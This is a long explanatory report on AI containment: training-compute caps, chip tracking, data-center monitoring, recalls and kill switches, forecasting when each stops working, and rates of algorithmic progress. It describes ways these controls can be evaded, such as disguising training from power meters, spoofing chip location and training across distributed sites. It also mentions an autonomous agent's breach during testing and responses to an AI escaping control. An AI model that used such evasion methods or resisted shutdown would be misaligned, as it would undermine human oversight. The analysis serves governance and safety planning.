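# Forecasting how long options for containing AI stay open, and deciding when estimates disagree

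## What containment options exist and why they can expire

AI containment means stopping or limiting a dangerous AI system, or keeping anyone from building one. A government could forbid very large training runs, track the specialised chips that AI needs, order a company to withdraw a model, or have the electricity to a data center cut. Each of these containment options works only while certain facts hold, such as the chips being in a few known places or only one company having a copy of the model. An option's containment window is the time during which it would still work if someone used it.

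In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It applies only to systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill as written might not have applied to the event that prompted it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

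California's government made a broader proposal that month. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The legislature would have to approve these recommendations, and California has no such shutdown power today, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

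### Training, inference and how to count computing power

During training, a program processes a vast amount of data and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model on an input to get an output. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run these "open-weight" models.

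Training runs are usually measured by their total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating point operations, as defined in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Because chips vary in speed, hardware is measured in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's speed with that of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists the H100's speed on paper as 1,979 trillion low-precision operations per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so Epoch AI's *ai chip owners* counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026.

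A single H100 running at its peak rated speed would need about 16 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and 10,000 of them would need about 14 hours. Real training runs fall well short of that speed, so they take longer.

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Both thresholds trigger duties without forbidding anything. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the two and points out that neither addresses inference.

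### The options

The table lists the main options, with the condition on which each depends.

| Option | What the authorities do | What must remain true |
|---|---|---|
| Capping training compute | Forbid training runs above a threshold | Dangerous models need more compute than the threshold allows |
| Tracking chips | Record where AI chips are made, sold and installed | Few chips have slipped out of sight |
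| Monitoring data centers | Check what the chips in large sites are doing | Inspectors can tell permitted work from forbidden work |
| Withholding or recalling a model | Block its release, or make the developer switch it off | No copy runs on hardware beyond the developer's control |
| Restricting networks | Cut a facility's connections to the outside | Authorities can reach every firm that carries its traffic |
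| Cutting power | Disconnect a facility from the grid | Someone knows where the model runs, and backup power does not keep it going |

A cap achieves little unless someone also tracks where the chips are and monitors what they are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to track chips. Inspectors can visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras. Alternatively, servers around the world can work out roughly where a chip is by sending it signals and timing its replies. This method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another device could then answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because a developer can spread one training run over many sites, and partly because so few factories make the chips.

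A government could account for 99 percent of the world's AI chips and still miss enough for a major secret project. One percent of 15 million H100-equivalents is 150,000, and training a frontier model may take no more than that.

Inspectors could monitor a data center by comparing a log of everything its chips have done with the inspectors' own checks, rerunning some of the logged work, and showing that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. They could also limit the flow of data in and out of each group of chips, leaving enough for a model to answer questions in text but too little for the group to join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart estimate that most such methods need years of research and development before anyone could rely on them, though physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. A related proposal is a chip that won't run without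 a valid license. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* traces it to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which says that today's versions would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

The remaining options deal with a model that already exists. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) set out an escalating sequence of responses to an AI system that has escaped its operators' control. The first step is detection. The developer or its cloud provider can then revoke the system's passwords and disconnect it, and the developer can shut down the model. If that fails, the data center's operator can close the facility. The next step is forced disconnection from the network. Cutting the grid supply is last because it is the most costly and least precise step. In two recent events, data centers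 kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues also find that US officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough today.

### What a full restraint regime would look like

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these options into one draft treaty, led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Governments would locate existing chips, move them into such facilities, check that they are not used for prohibited training, and track new chips from the factory onward. The treaty would also ban research aimed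 at more capable general AI or at methods that would defeat the monitoring. Existing models could stay in use.

The treaty's limits are best guesses, and they are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model of 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would ban training runs of a size that was already ordinary. The chip limit and the training cap fit together reasonably well. Sixteen H100s at half their rated speed would need about two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small hidden cluster would be very slow to exceed it. The same cluster would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. Two years is a comfortable margin only while a dangerous model needs 10²⁴ FLOP, and that requirement falls as training methods improve.

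Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up beneficial capabilities and the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also concede that it would leave existing chips intact, so a country that withdrew could quickly start a large training run. Destroying the chips and the chip factories might prevent that for a decade or more, but it would require much greater sacrifices.

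### Why training is easier to restrict than use

Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it. That gap is the main argument for acting at the training stage. Tens of thousands of chips fill a large building, draw a lot of power and leave a trail of purchases, while a few chips fit in a rack. As Colgan and colleagues also note, the sites that could run a system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train it.

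Models are harder to contain because they are easy to copy. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many machines and saves intermediate versions. A country that deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove it to a rival, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, California officials acknowledge that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says that AI is on phones, laptops and networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

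Containment becomes harder once a dangerous model exists, because a government then has to watch every place capable of running one, not just the places capable of training one. Barnett thinks the places capable of running one would very likely include clusters too small for anyone to be monitoring.

The gap between training and inference compute reflects current methods, though, and could narrow. Developers already get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer, which is called inference-time scaling. *Beyond Training*, drawing on earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists this as one of four ways to reach frontier capability while staying under a training threshold. The other three are fine-tuning a smaller model on additional data, reusing components of existing models, and expanding a model after training. All four weaken a training cap. But inference-time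 scaling may also help the authorities, because if dangerous performance requires a lot of inference, it may be possible only on large clusters that they can monitor.

### Whether restraint is warranted at all

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the treaty they propose does not exist, and that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt development. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin describes President Trump as strongly opposed to slowing the frontier and to any binding AI regulation. Wiblin, who wants Congress to act, also cites polling in which four in five Americans favour keeping AI safety rules even if they slow development, though supporting safety rules is very different from supporting a treaty that bans research.

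Others object to particular options. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Countries without the hardware to train their own models can download smaller open-weight ones and adapt them on conventional servers, so for them the main attraction is that these models are easy to copy. The paper also grants that the same openness lets people remove a model's safeguards, and that the benefit and the risk cannot be separated. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that lawmakers want kill switches without having settled who would use them, what they would shut off, or when that would be justified.

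A forecast of how long restraint will stay possible is still needed, and it is as useful to people who think the case for restraint is unproven as to those who favour it. Supporters want to know how soon governments must act, while a long forecast would give the unconvinced time to wait for better evidence before accepting the drawbacks of restraint.

### Why the window is not the date of human-level AI

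A containment option can expire well before human-level AI arrives. If enough chips spread to places that nobody tracks, or if developers learn to train large models across many small sites, a cap on training may become unenforceable while every existing model is still harmless. A government that waited for a visibly dangerous system before imposing a cap would then be unable to enforce it.

Some containment options can stay open after the first human-level AI systems arrive. If those systems need thousands of chips to run, controlling large data centers would still limit what anyone could do with them. A recall could also still work on a very capable model, as long as its weights had never left the developer's machines and the model could not move itself elsewhere.

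A system may become worth containing before it reaches human-level ability. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to build a dangerous successor, and a system could do that while remaining worse than people at many other tasks.

The time needed to set up an option also moves the deadline for starting it earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that chip tracking takes three years to set up and would stop working in 2032, and that human-level AI arrives in 2036. The last useful year to begin would be 2029. If human-level AI arrived in 2045 instead, that year would still be 2029, unless the same slowdown also delayed the spread of chips.

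In practice, containment options don't expire on clear dates. Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. He concludes that they should act early. A sceptic can reply that the same ignorance would have justified early action in any year, and that anyone asking governments to accept the drawbacks of acting now should give them at least a rough estimate of how long they could safely wait.

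## Stating a question about a window that can be answered

A rough estimate of how long governments could safely wait is useful only if people can later tell whether it was right. Forecasters check this with the clairvoyance test, under which someone who could see the future should be able to say for certain whether the event happened. According to Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the rules of a public forecasting site, "Will the US decline as a world power?" struggles to pass. "When does compute governance stop working?" also struggles, because a clairvoyant would first need to know which rule the question meant, who was enforcing it, and how badly it had to fail.

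### What the question has to specify

A question about a containment window needs to specify six things: the option, who would use it, against whom, how much assurance they want, the event that would close the window, and the lead time.

Naming the option matters because "compute governance" covers measures that fail at different times. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of a training cap into three tasks for inspectors: preventing misuse of monitored chips, steering new chips into monitored sites, and finding undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as dangerous training comes to need less hardware.

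Whether a window is still open can also depend on which parties the question is about. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a treaty between the NATO states and China that leaves out some countries with less ability to build frontier AI, but still enough to matter. Such a treaty could keep restraining the signatories' own companies for years after it had failed to restrain a country outside it.

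The level of assurance a government requires can by itself change whether an option counts as open. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data to test whether a power meter could reveal a training run. Their method caught at least 96 percent of runs when the operator didn't try to hide them, and at least 87 percent over a day against the most effective disguise they tried. A government that needed to catch 80 percent of runs would call this option open, but one that needed to catch 95 percent would call it closed against an operator using that disguise.

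The closing event is the hardest part to write. Finke, discussing conditions for relaxing a treaty, separates accuracy (does the condition capture the real risk?) from verifiability (can everyone agree that it has been met?) and finds that more of one generally means less of the other. Closing events have the same problem. "A hidden project could train a catastrophically dangerous model" is accurate, but nobody could check it. "More than 500,000 AI chips have no known owner" is much easier to check but only loosely related to danger. A workable compromise is Koopmanschap and Barten's enforcement breaking point, the amount of compute or the facility size below which an enforcement measure stops working.

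### Subtracting the lead time

An option that would still work today may already be too slow to use. The calculation is:

usable window = closing date − (detection time + decision time + implementation time)

The closing date is counted in months from today. Detection lasts until officials know they need the option, decision until they order it, and implementation until it takes effect.

Finke considers a country outside the treaty that has bought enough chips for a run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a site for them. The fastest plan he cites for a gigawatt-scale data center takes 12 months, and the fastest build of a frontier data center so far took about 4. Suppose, for illustration, that the signatories want to stop the project with sanctions before the site opens. They need 2 months to notice the construction, 3 to agree on sanctions and 4 for the sanctions to work, or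 9 months in all. That leaves 3 months to spare if construction takes 12 months, but if it takes 4, the sanctions work 5 months after the site opens. Agreeing on the sanctions in advance would save 3 months, but they would still work 2 months too late.

Larger options take longer to set up. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that the technical, legal and institutional systems needed to halt AI on demand could take years to build. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* likewise contrasts regulatory processes that take years with its forecast of rapid change in AI.

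Flood planners on the Thames Estuary use the same subtraction, as Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008) describe in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*. The planners choose an indicator, such as the sea level, and the threshold at which the defences need work. They project when the indicator will reach the threshold, then subtract the time needed to plan and build to get a "decision point". They use an earlier decision point to allow for uncertainty in the projection.

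Estimates of the closing date and the lead time can both be wrong at once. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Adaptation Pathway Project* now says that upgrading the flood defences will take significantly longer than previously thought, and that some of them need raising earlier. A forecast of a containment window should therefore give a range for both the lead time and the closing date.

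### Replacing one vague question with three

When a question fails the clairvoyance test, Metaculus suggests asking several specific ones instead. It also advises question writers to define every term, name a reliable source for the answer, and say what happens if that source disappears. Without clear definitions, a question can be hard to settle. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a bet made in 2016 about restaurants selling cultured meat for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly" selling it meant or what counted as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to decide.

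"When does compute governance stop working?" could become the three questions below. Nobody can look up whether a model is dangerous, so two of the questions use a reference model, which is the top scorer on a named benchmark on 1 January 2027. A "match" is any later model that equals the reference model's score.

| Question | What settles it | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|---|
| When will more than 500,000 AI chips have no known owner? | Epoch AI's ownership data, or a named substitute if Epoch AI stops publishing | Possibly already |
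| When could a hidden site of 10,000 H100s train a match within a year? | A published estimate that someone trained a match with less than 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Early 2030 |
| When could someone train a match under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP? | The same kind of estimate, below 10²⁴ FLOP | Mid-2035 |

The first answer is based on counts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

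The other two dates are invented, but they follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose that a match takes 10²⁸ FLOP at the start of 2027 and that the requirement then falls threefold every year. After 3.2 years it will have fallen about 33-fold, enough for 10,000 H100s running at half their rated speed to do the job in a year. (Koopmanschap and Barten find that undisguised sites remain mostly detectable down to about that size.) After 8.4 years it will have fallen 10,000-fold, which brings it down to the cap.

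The date also depends on the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set a strict limit on training: one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. On the same assumptions, a cap of 10²⁷ would fail in early 2029, more than six years before a cap of 10²⁴. Threefold a year is the slowest estimate Barnett cites. At the fastest, sixtyfold a year, even the 10²⁴ cap would fail by the spring of 2029.

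A precise question can still be the wrong one. Half a million chips without a known owner might be scattered among thousands of small firms that never pool them. A secret project won't publish its training compute, so the lower two questions could resolve long after the real window had closed. *Improving judgments of existential risk* points out that forecasting short-run events helps only if those events are precursors of the outcome that matters. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way of finding such events. They interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 forecasters with strong track records, and drew up 75 questions whose answers would considerably change the participants' views about AI risk. They also asked how much each answer would tell people about the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The same test would suit containment windows, where a question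 is worth asking only if some answer to it would change the forecast.

### Barnett's fifteen pathways

Barnett gives the fullest list of possible closing events. He starts from a regime like the draft treaty in the previous section, describes fifteen developments ("pathways") that could make it unworkable, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
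|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips | Operators learn to fool the monitoring |
| Threshold erosion | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; research restrictions fail | |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases an autonomous one | | |
| Political feasibility | | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | AI companies' influence; states refuse verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

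The five pathways in the "almost impossible" column all involve knowledge or copies of a model, and nobody can reliably take either back. In principle, governments could change the reversible pathways by making different decisions. The six difficult pathways mostly involve things that have already spread, such as chips, techniques, habits and alliances.

Some of the less obvious pathways would come from governments. A state that expects a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Another might obey the ban but refuse to let inspectors into its military data centers, so its rivals could never be sure it was complying. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, so such a refusal need not last. A war between the United States and China would be worse, since it could end the talks and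 give both sides a reason to build more powerful systems.

Barnett has a stake in the argument because he works at MIRI, which calls a global halt the only sufficient response to the current situation, and he co-wrote the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. His paper gives no date or probability for any pathway, and the ratings are his own judgement. It lists fifteen ways the window could close but has no matching list of ways it could widen, such as better methods of finding hidden sites, although some of his policy proposals would widen it. None of this makes a particular pathway wrong, and people with more doubts about restraint also want to keep the option. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes the risks that restraint could concentrate power, give ground to authoritarian regimes or provoke a backlash, but still favours being able to restrain AI.

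### Why the pathways cannot be treated as independent

Barnett also draws a grid with a row and a column for each pathway. A "C" means the pathway in the row may directly cause the one in the column. An "E" means it makes the effects of the one in the column worse.

Eight of the other fourteen pathways may directly cause the development of a dangerous model, which may then cause its release. Eight pathways, six of which are also in the first group, may cause or worsen a refusal of international verification. Some of the links are circular. For example, if research restrictions fail, someone may develop a dangerous model, and a model that can do AI research makes restrictions on human researchers much less useful.

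A forecaster who estimates each pathway separately and then multiplies the estimates will therefore get the wrong total. Suppose research restrictions have a 30 percent chance of failing by 2032. If they fail, distributed training and algorithmic progress each have a 70 percent chance of defeating the training cap by then. If they hold, each has a 10 percent chance. In either case, the two pathways are independent of each other. The overall chance for each is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 10 = 28 percent.

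| By 2032 | Treating the two as independent | Allowing for the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one defeats the cap | 48% | 41% |
| Both defeat the cap | 8% | 15% |

The direction of the error depends on the closing event. Assuming the two developments are independent overstates the probability of closure if either one alone would close the window, and gives about half the true probability if closure takes both.

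When nobody knows how two developments are connected, the Fréchet inequalities still give limits on the chance that either or both happen. If each has a 28 percent chance, the chance of at least one is between 28 and 56 percent, and the chance of both is between 0 and 28 percent. For a long list, the limits are very wide. If each of fifteen pathways has a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one happens could be anything from 5 to 75 percent. Treating them as independent gives 54 percent, which looks far more precise than it is.

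Starting with the shared causes works better. A forecaster can ask whether research restrictions will hold, estimate the other pathways separately for each answer, and then combine the results. The "E" entries need different treatment because they affect the damage a pathway does but not necessarily its likelihood. For example, untracked chips don't make a breakthrough in distributed training more likely, but they give more hardware to anyone who wants to exploit one.

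### Impossible, or only more expensive

Barnett distinguishes developments that would make restraint infeasible from those that would only make it more burdensome or intrusive. If operators learned to fool the monitoring equipment, governments could still switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. The cap would hold, but nobody could use those chips for AI. If distributed training improved, governments could monitor smaller clusters, though they would have to inspect many more places. Barnett also suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

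Other developments leave no such fallback. No realistic number of inspectors would be enough if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, or if thousands of people had downloaded one that runs on a few chips.

A forecast should therefore state how much disruption enforcement is allowed to cause. "The cap still works" could mean that it works while ordinary AI services continue, or that it works if governments switch off every large data center in the world. Those two windows could close many years apart, and political support for the cap may end well before enforcement becomes technically impossible. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and commercial obstacles out of their analysis and warn that these may limit enforcement sooner than technical ones, so their breaking points are better read as the latest dates at which enforcement could fail than as the most likely dates.

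### Whether anyone could see the point of no return

Barnett argues that governments may not notice a point of no return until they have passed it. This argument is stronger for some pathways than for others, and it hardly applies to the four he rates as reversible.

The argument that a window can close before anyone notices is most convincing for dangerous models. Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, and Scher and colleagues find no reliable way to forecast when dangerous abilities will appear. Thieves could copy a model's weights without anyone noticing. Even an open release, which has a public date, may look harmless until someone modifies the model. A new and much more efficient way of building AI could arrive with little warning.

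It is weakest for chip production. Barnett himself notes that new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature, and that only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. A second supply chain would probably be visible for years before it mattered.

Several pathways can be measured only in part. Analysts can estimate the number of chips that have no known owner. Distributed training leaves a public record, including a model with 72 billion weights that a group trained over the internet, but a secret state programme would leave none. Researchers can measure algorithmic progress after the fact, though the estimates Barnett cites differ twentyfold. Polls, lobbying and treaty negotiations happen largely in public, but nobody can say at what point dependence on AI would make restraint politically impossible.

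For these pathways, analysts can see the trend without knowing where the limit lies. The planners had a similar problem with the Thames Barrier, which becomes less reliable if it closes too often. They set a limit of 70 closures a year and planned around it. A government could do the same with untracked chips by choosing a cautious number and defining the closing event as reaching it. Barnett's argument is a good reason to choose a low number, though how early to act also depends on the downsides of acting, which a later section covers.

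When a pathway leaves no trace, a forecaster has no trend to project and can only estimate a hazard rate, the chance that the window closes in a given year if it is still open. If that rate were 10 percent a year, for example, the window would have a 59 percent chance of still being open after five years.

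## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Barnett's slowest and fastest estimates of algorithmic progress, threefold and sixtyfold a year, lead to very different forecasts. In Scher and Thiergart's example, which uses the slower rate, matching a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. At sixtyfold a year, it would take about three H100s.

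Both figures describe catch-up algorithmic progress, the factor by which the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls each year. This includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. The factor doesn't measure how fast the best models improve, because developers also improve them by using more compute.

### How researchers measure the rate

The simplest method starts with a capability level, such as a score of 50 on some test. The researcher lists the models that reached it, keeps each one that took less training compute than any before it, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. The slope of the line gives the yearly factor. Suppose, for illustration, that three models set successive records:

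| Release date | Training compute (FLOP) | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 10 × 10²⁴ | 25.0 |
| January 2025 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 24.2 |
| January 2026 | 0.63 × 10²⁴ | 23.8 |

The best-fitting line falls by a factor of about 4 a year (0.6 powers of ten). If the first developer had been wasteful and used 10²⁶ FLOP, the line would fall by a factor of about 13 a year (1.1 powers of ten), even though later developers' methods would be no better.

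Closely spaced releases cause a similar problem. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a careless analyst could conclude from this that the compute needed falls fivefold every month, or about 240 million-fold a year.

The alternative is to fit one statistical model to all the data, relating capability to both compute and time. This uses many more AI models, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the assumed relationship is right.

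### From threefold to sixtyfold

The familiar figure of threefold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and measured how well each one predicted the next piece of text in standard collections. Their formula relates a model's prediction error to its number of weights (N), its amount of training data (D) and the years since a starting date (t):

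error = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Of these, a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods make each weight and each piece of data more effective. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a fixed error falls by a factor of e^(a+b) a year.

One version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months, or falls by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95 percent interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months (6.3× to 1.8× a year). This matches the 2–6× a year that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes from a 2024 study. Another version of the paper gives a much wider 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months (64× to 1.5× a year).

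The estimate is now dated, since its data end in 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason step by step.

The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues covers more of training. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then assumed that a model's capability equals k × ln(training compute) + b, where b is higher for better methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

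To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. With b rising by 0.297 a year, this means the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 6× a year, with a range of 1× to 50×. Small errors in k change the estimate a lot because k is in the exponent. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20, which gives 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives 20×. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

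They also tried other methods on essentially the same data:

| Method | Yearly factor |
|---|---|
| Main method, following the most capable models | 6 (range 1–50) |
| Main method, following the most efficient models | 9 (range 3–40) |
| Finding k from all models with known compute | 2.7 or 3.5, depending on which models they followed |
| Ordinary regression on compute and date | 20 (95% interval 7–40) |
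| Lines through separate capability levels | Median 10 (range 2–400) |

The choice of estimation method alone can therefore move the central estimate from about 3× to 20×. The estimate in the third row is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and this approach attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. The regression in the fourth row also has trouble separating the two effects.

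MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contains the highest estimate. Its author, Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, fitted lines to data on models from 2023 to 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Depending on the capability level, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2 to 30,000 a year, with a median of 16. Using weights he chose by judgement, he calculated a mean of 57× a year, which he rounds to 60×.

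That mean depends heavily on the one capability level that gave 30,000×. Without it, the same weights give about 25×. The median is much less sensitive to such a result and is the better summary of Scher's data. His own forecast for the following year is about 20×, not 60×, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

He also compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. The later one, released seven and a half months after the earlier one, performed better with about a tenth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of at least 40 a year. Because this is one developer's best case, it shows that such a rate is possible but not that it is typical.

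### The dispute over the MIRI estimate

A commenter on the post blamed the high figure on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which many people believe used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a weighted mean of 44× and the same median of 16×. The commenter withdrew the claim but thought the mean had still changed a lot given that only two models were removed.

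The same commenter considered the method unreliable because its results varied so widely. Scher replied that he had little confidence in any particular number, but that even the lower results were generally above the 3× he had previously believed. The commenter agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up when post-training is included.

They disagreed more about what the number measures. Developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions may leak into training data. Scher accepted both as limitations. In a 2025 study, Ho and colleagues looked for such tuning by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with ones whose results they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. For comparison, frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year. Tuning probably explains some of the measured progress,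 but this test gives no sign that tuning explains most of it.

Reasoning models raise a harder problem because they rely on inference-time scaling, so low training compute no longer means low total compute. Scher replied that running a model usually costs little compared with what a malicious group could spend, and cited an experiment in which each successful cyberattack cost about $24. The commenter thought the cost still mattered for the hardest tasks today's models can do. How much it matters for containment depends on whether the dangerous use needs a few long answers or millions of them.

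AI companies often keep their training compute secret, so the analysis leaves out important models, which could bias the result in either direction. For example, OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, and including it would make that line less steep. But the commenter expected such omissions to make estimates too low on the whole.

Scher and the commenter made similar predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year someone would match its score with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentyfold fall. The commenter predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a thirteenfold fall, but thought this measure would overstate real catch-up. Both predictions were for 29 September 2026, so new compute estimates can show which was closer.

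### Distillation and what it means for a cap

The 2025 study leaves distilled models out of its main estimate, while Scher includes them. In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. That 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so an efficiency estimate that includes distilled models understates the total compute needed to produce them.

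Scher argues that this is fair, because people who want to catch up can use existing models. He is right if the question is when someone could reproduce an existing model. But if the closing event is the first training of a dangerous model under a cap, there is no stronger model to distill, so a rate that relies on distillation will be too high. Governments could also slow catch-up by restricting outsiders' access to the strongest models.

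### Estimates from 2026

Anson Ho, who led both of Epoch AI's studies, reviewed the evidence and criticized his own work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. None of the estimates fully covers post-training, where public data on compute are scarce. This omission could be large, since Ho notes that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some benchmarks.

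His best guess for all of training is that efficiency improves 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×, and he warns that his guess might change from day to day. He also finds 10× hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models' designs are fairly similar. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data.

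Several other sources give lower figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4× a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the algorithmic part of the fall in the price of running models at about 3× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines that result with the 2024 pre-training estimate to set its own baseline. These figures support each other less than they seem to, because a fall in the cost of running models is different from a fall in the cost of training them.

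The lowest recent figure comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses the contest's published records and finds that efficiency rose about 1.6× a year between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.2× after a rough allowance for better data. The contest keeps model size and data nearly constant, so the figure leaves out gains that appear only in larger models. Competitors also use tricks that work only at that size, which would make the figure too high.

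The rate also varies by task. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the highest score that models usually reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tasks, these limits, when fitted to older models, still described newer ones well. In mathematics, the limit kept rising. The stable limits are evidence against rapid progress on every task, though a limit has little room to rise on a task that models have nearly mastered. A forecaster worried about a particular danger, such as help with cyberattacks, would do better with a rate measured on that kind of task.

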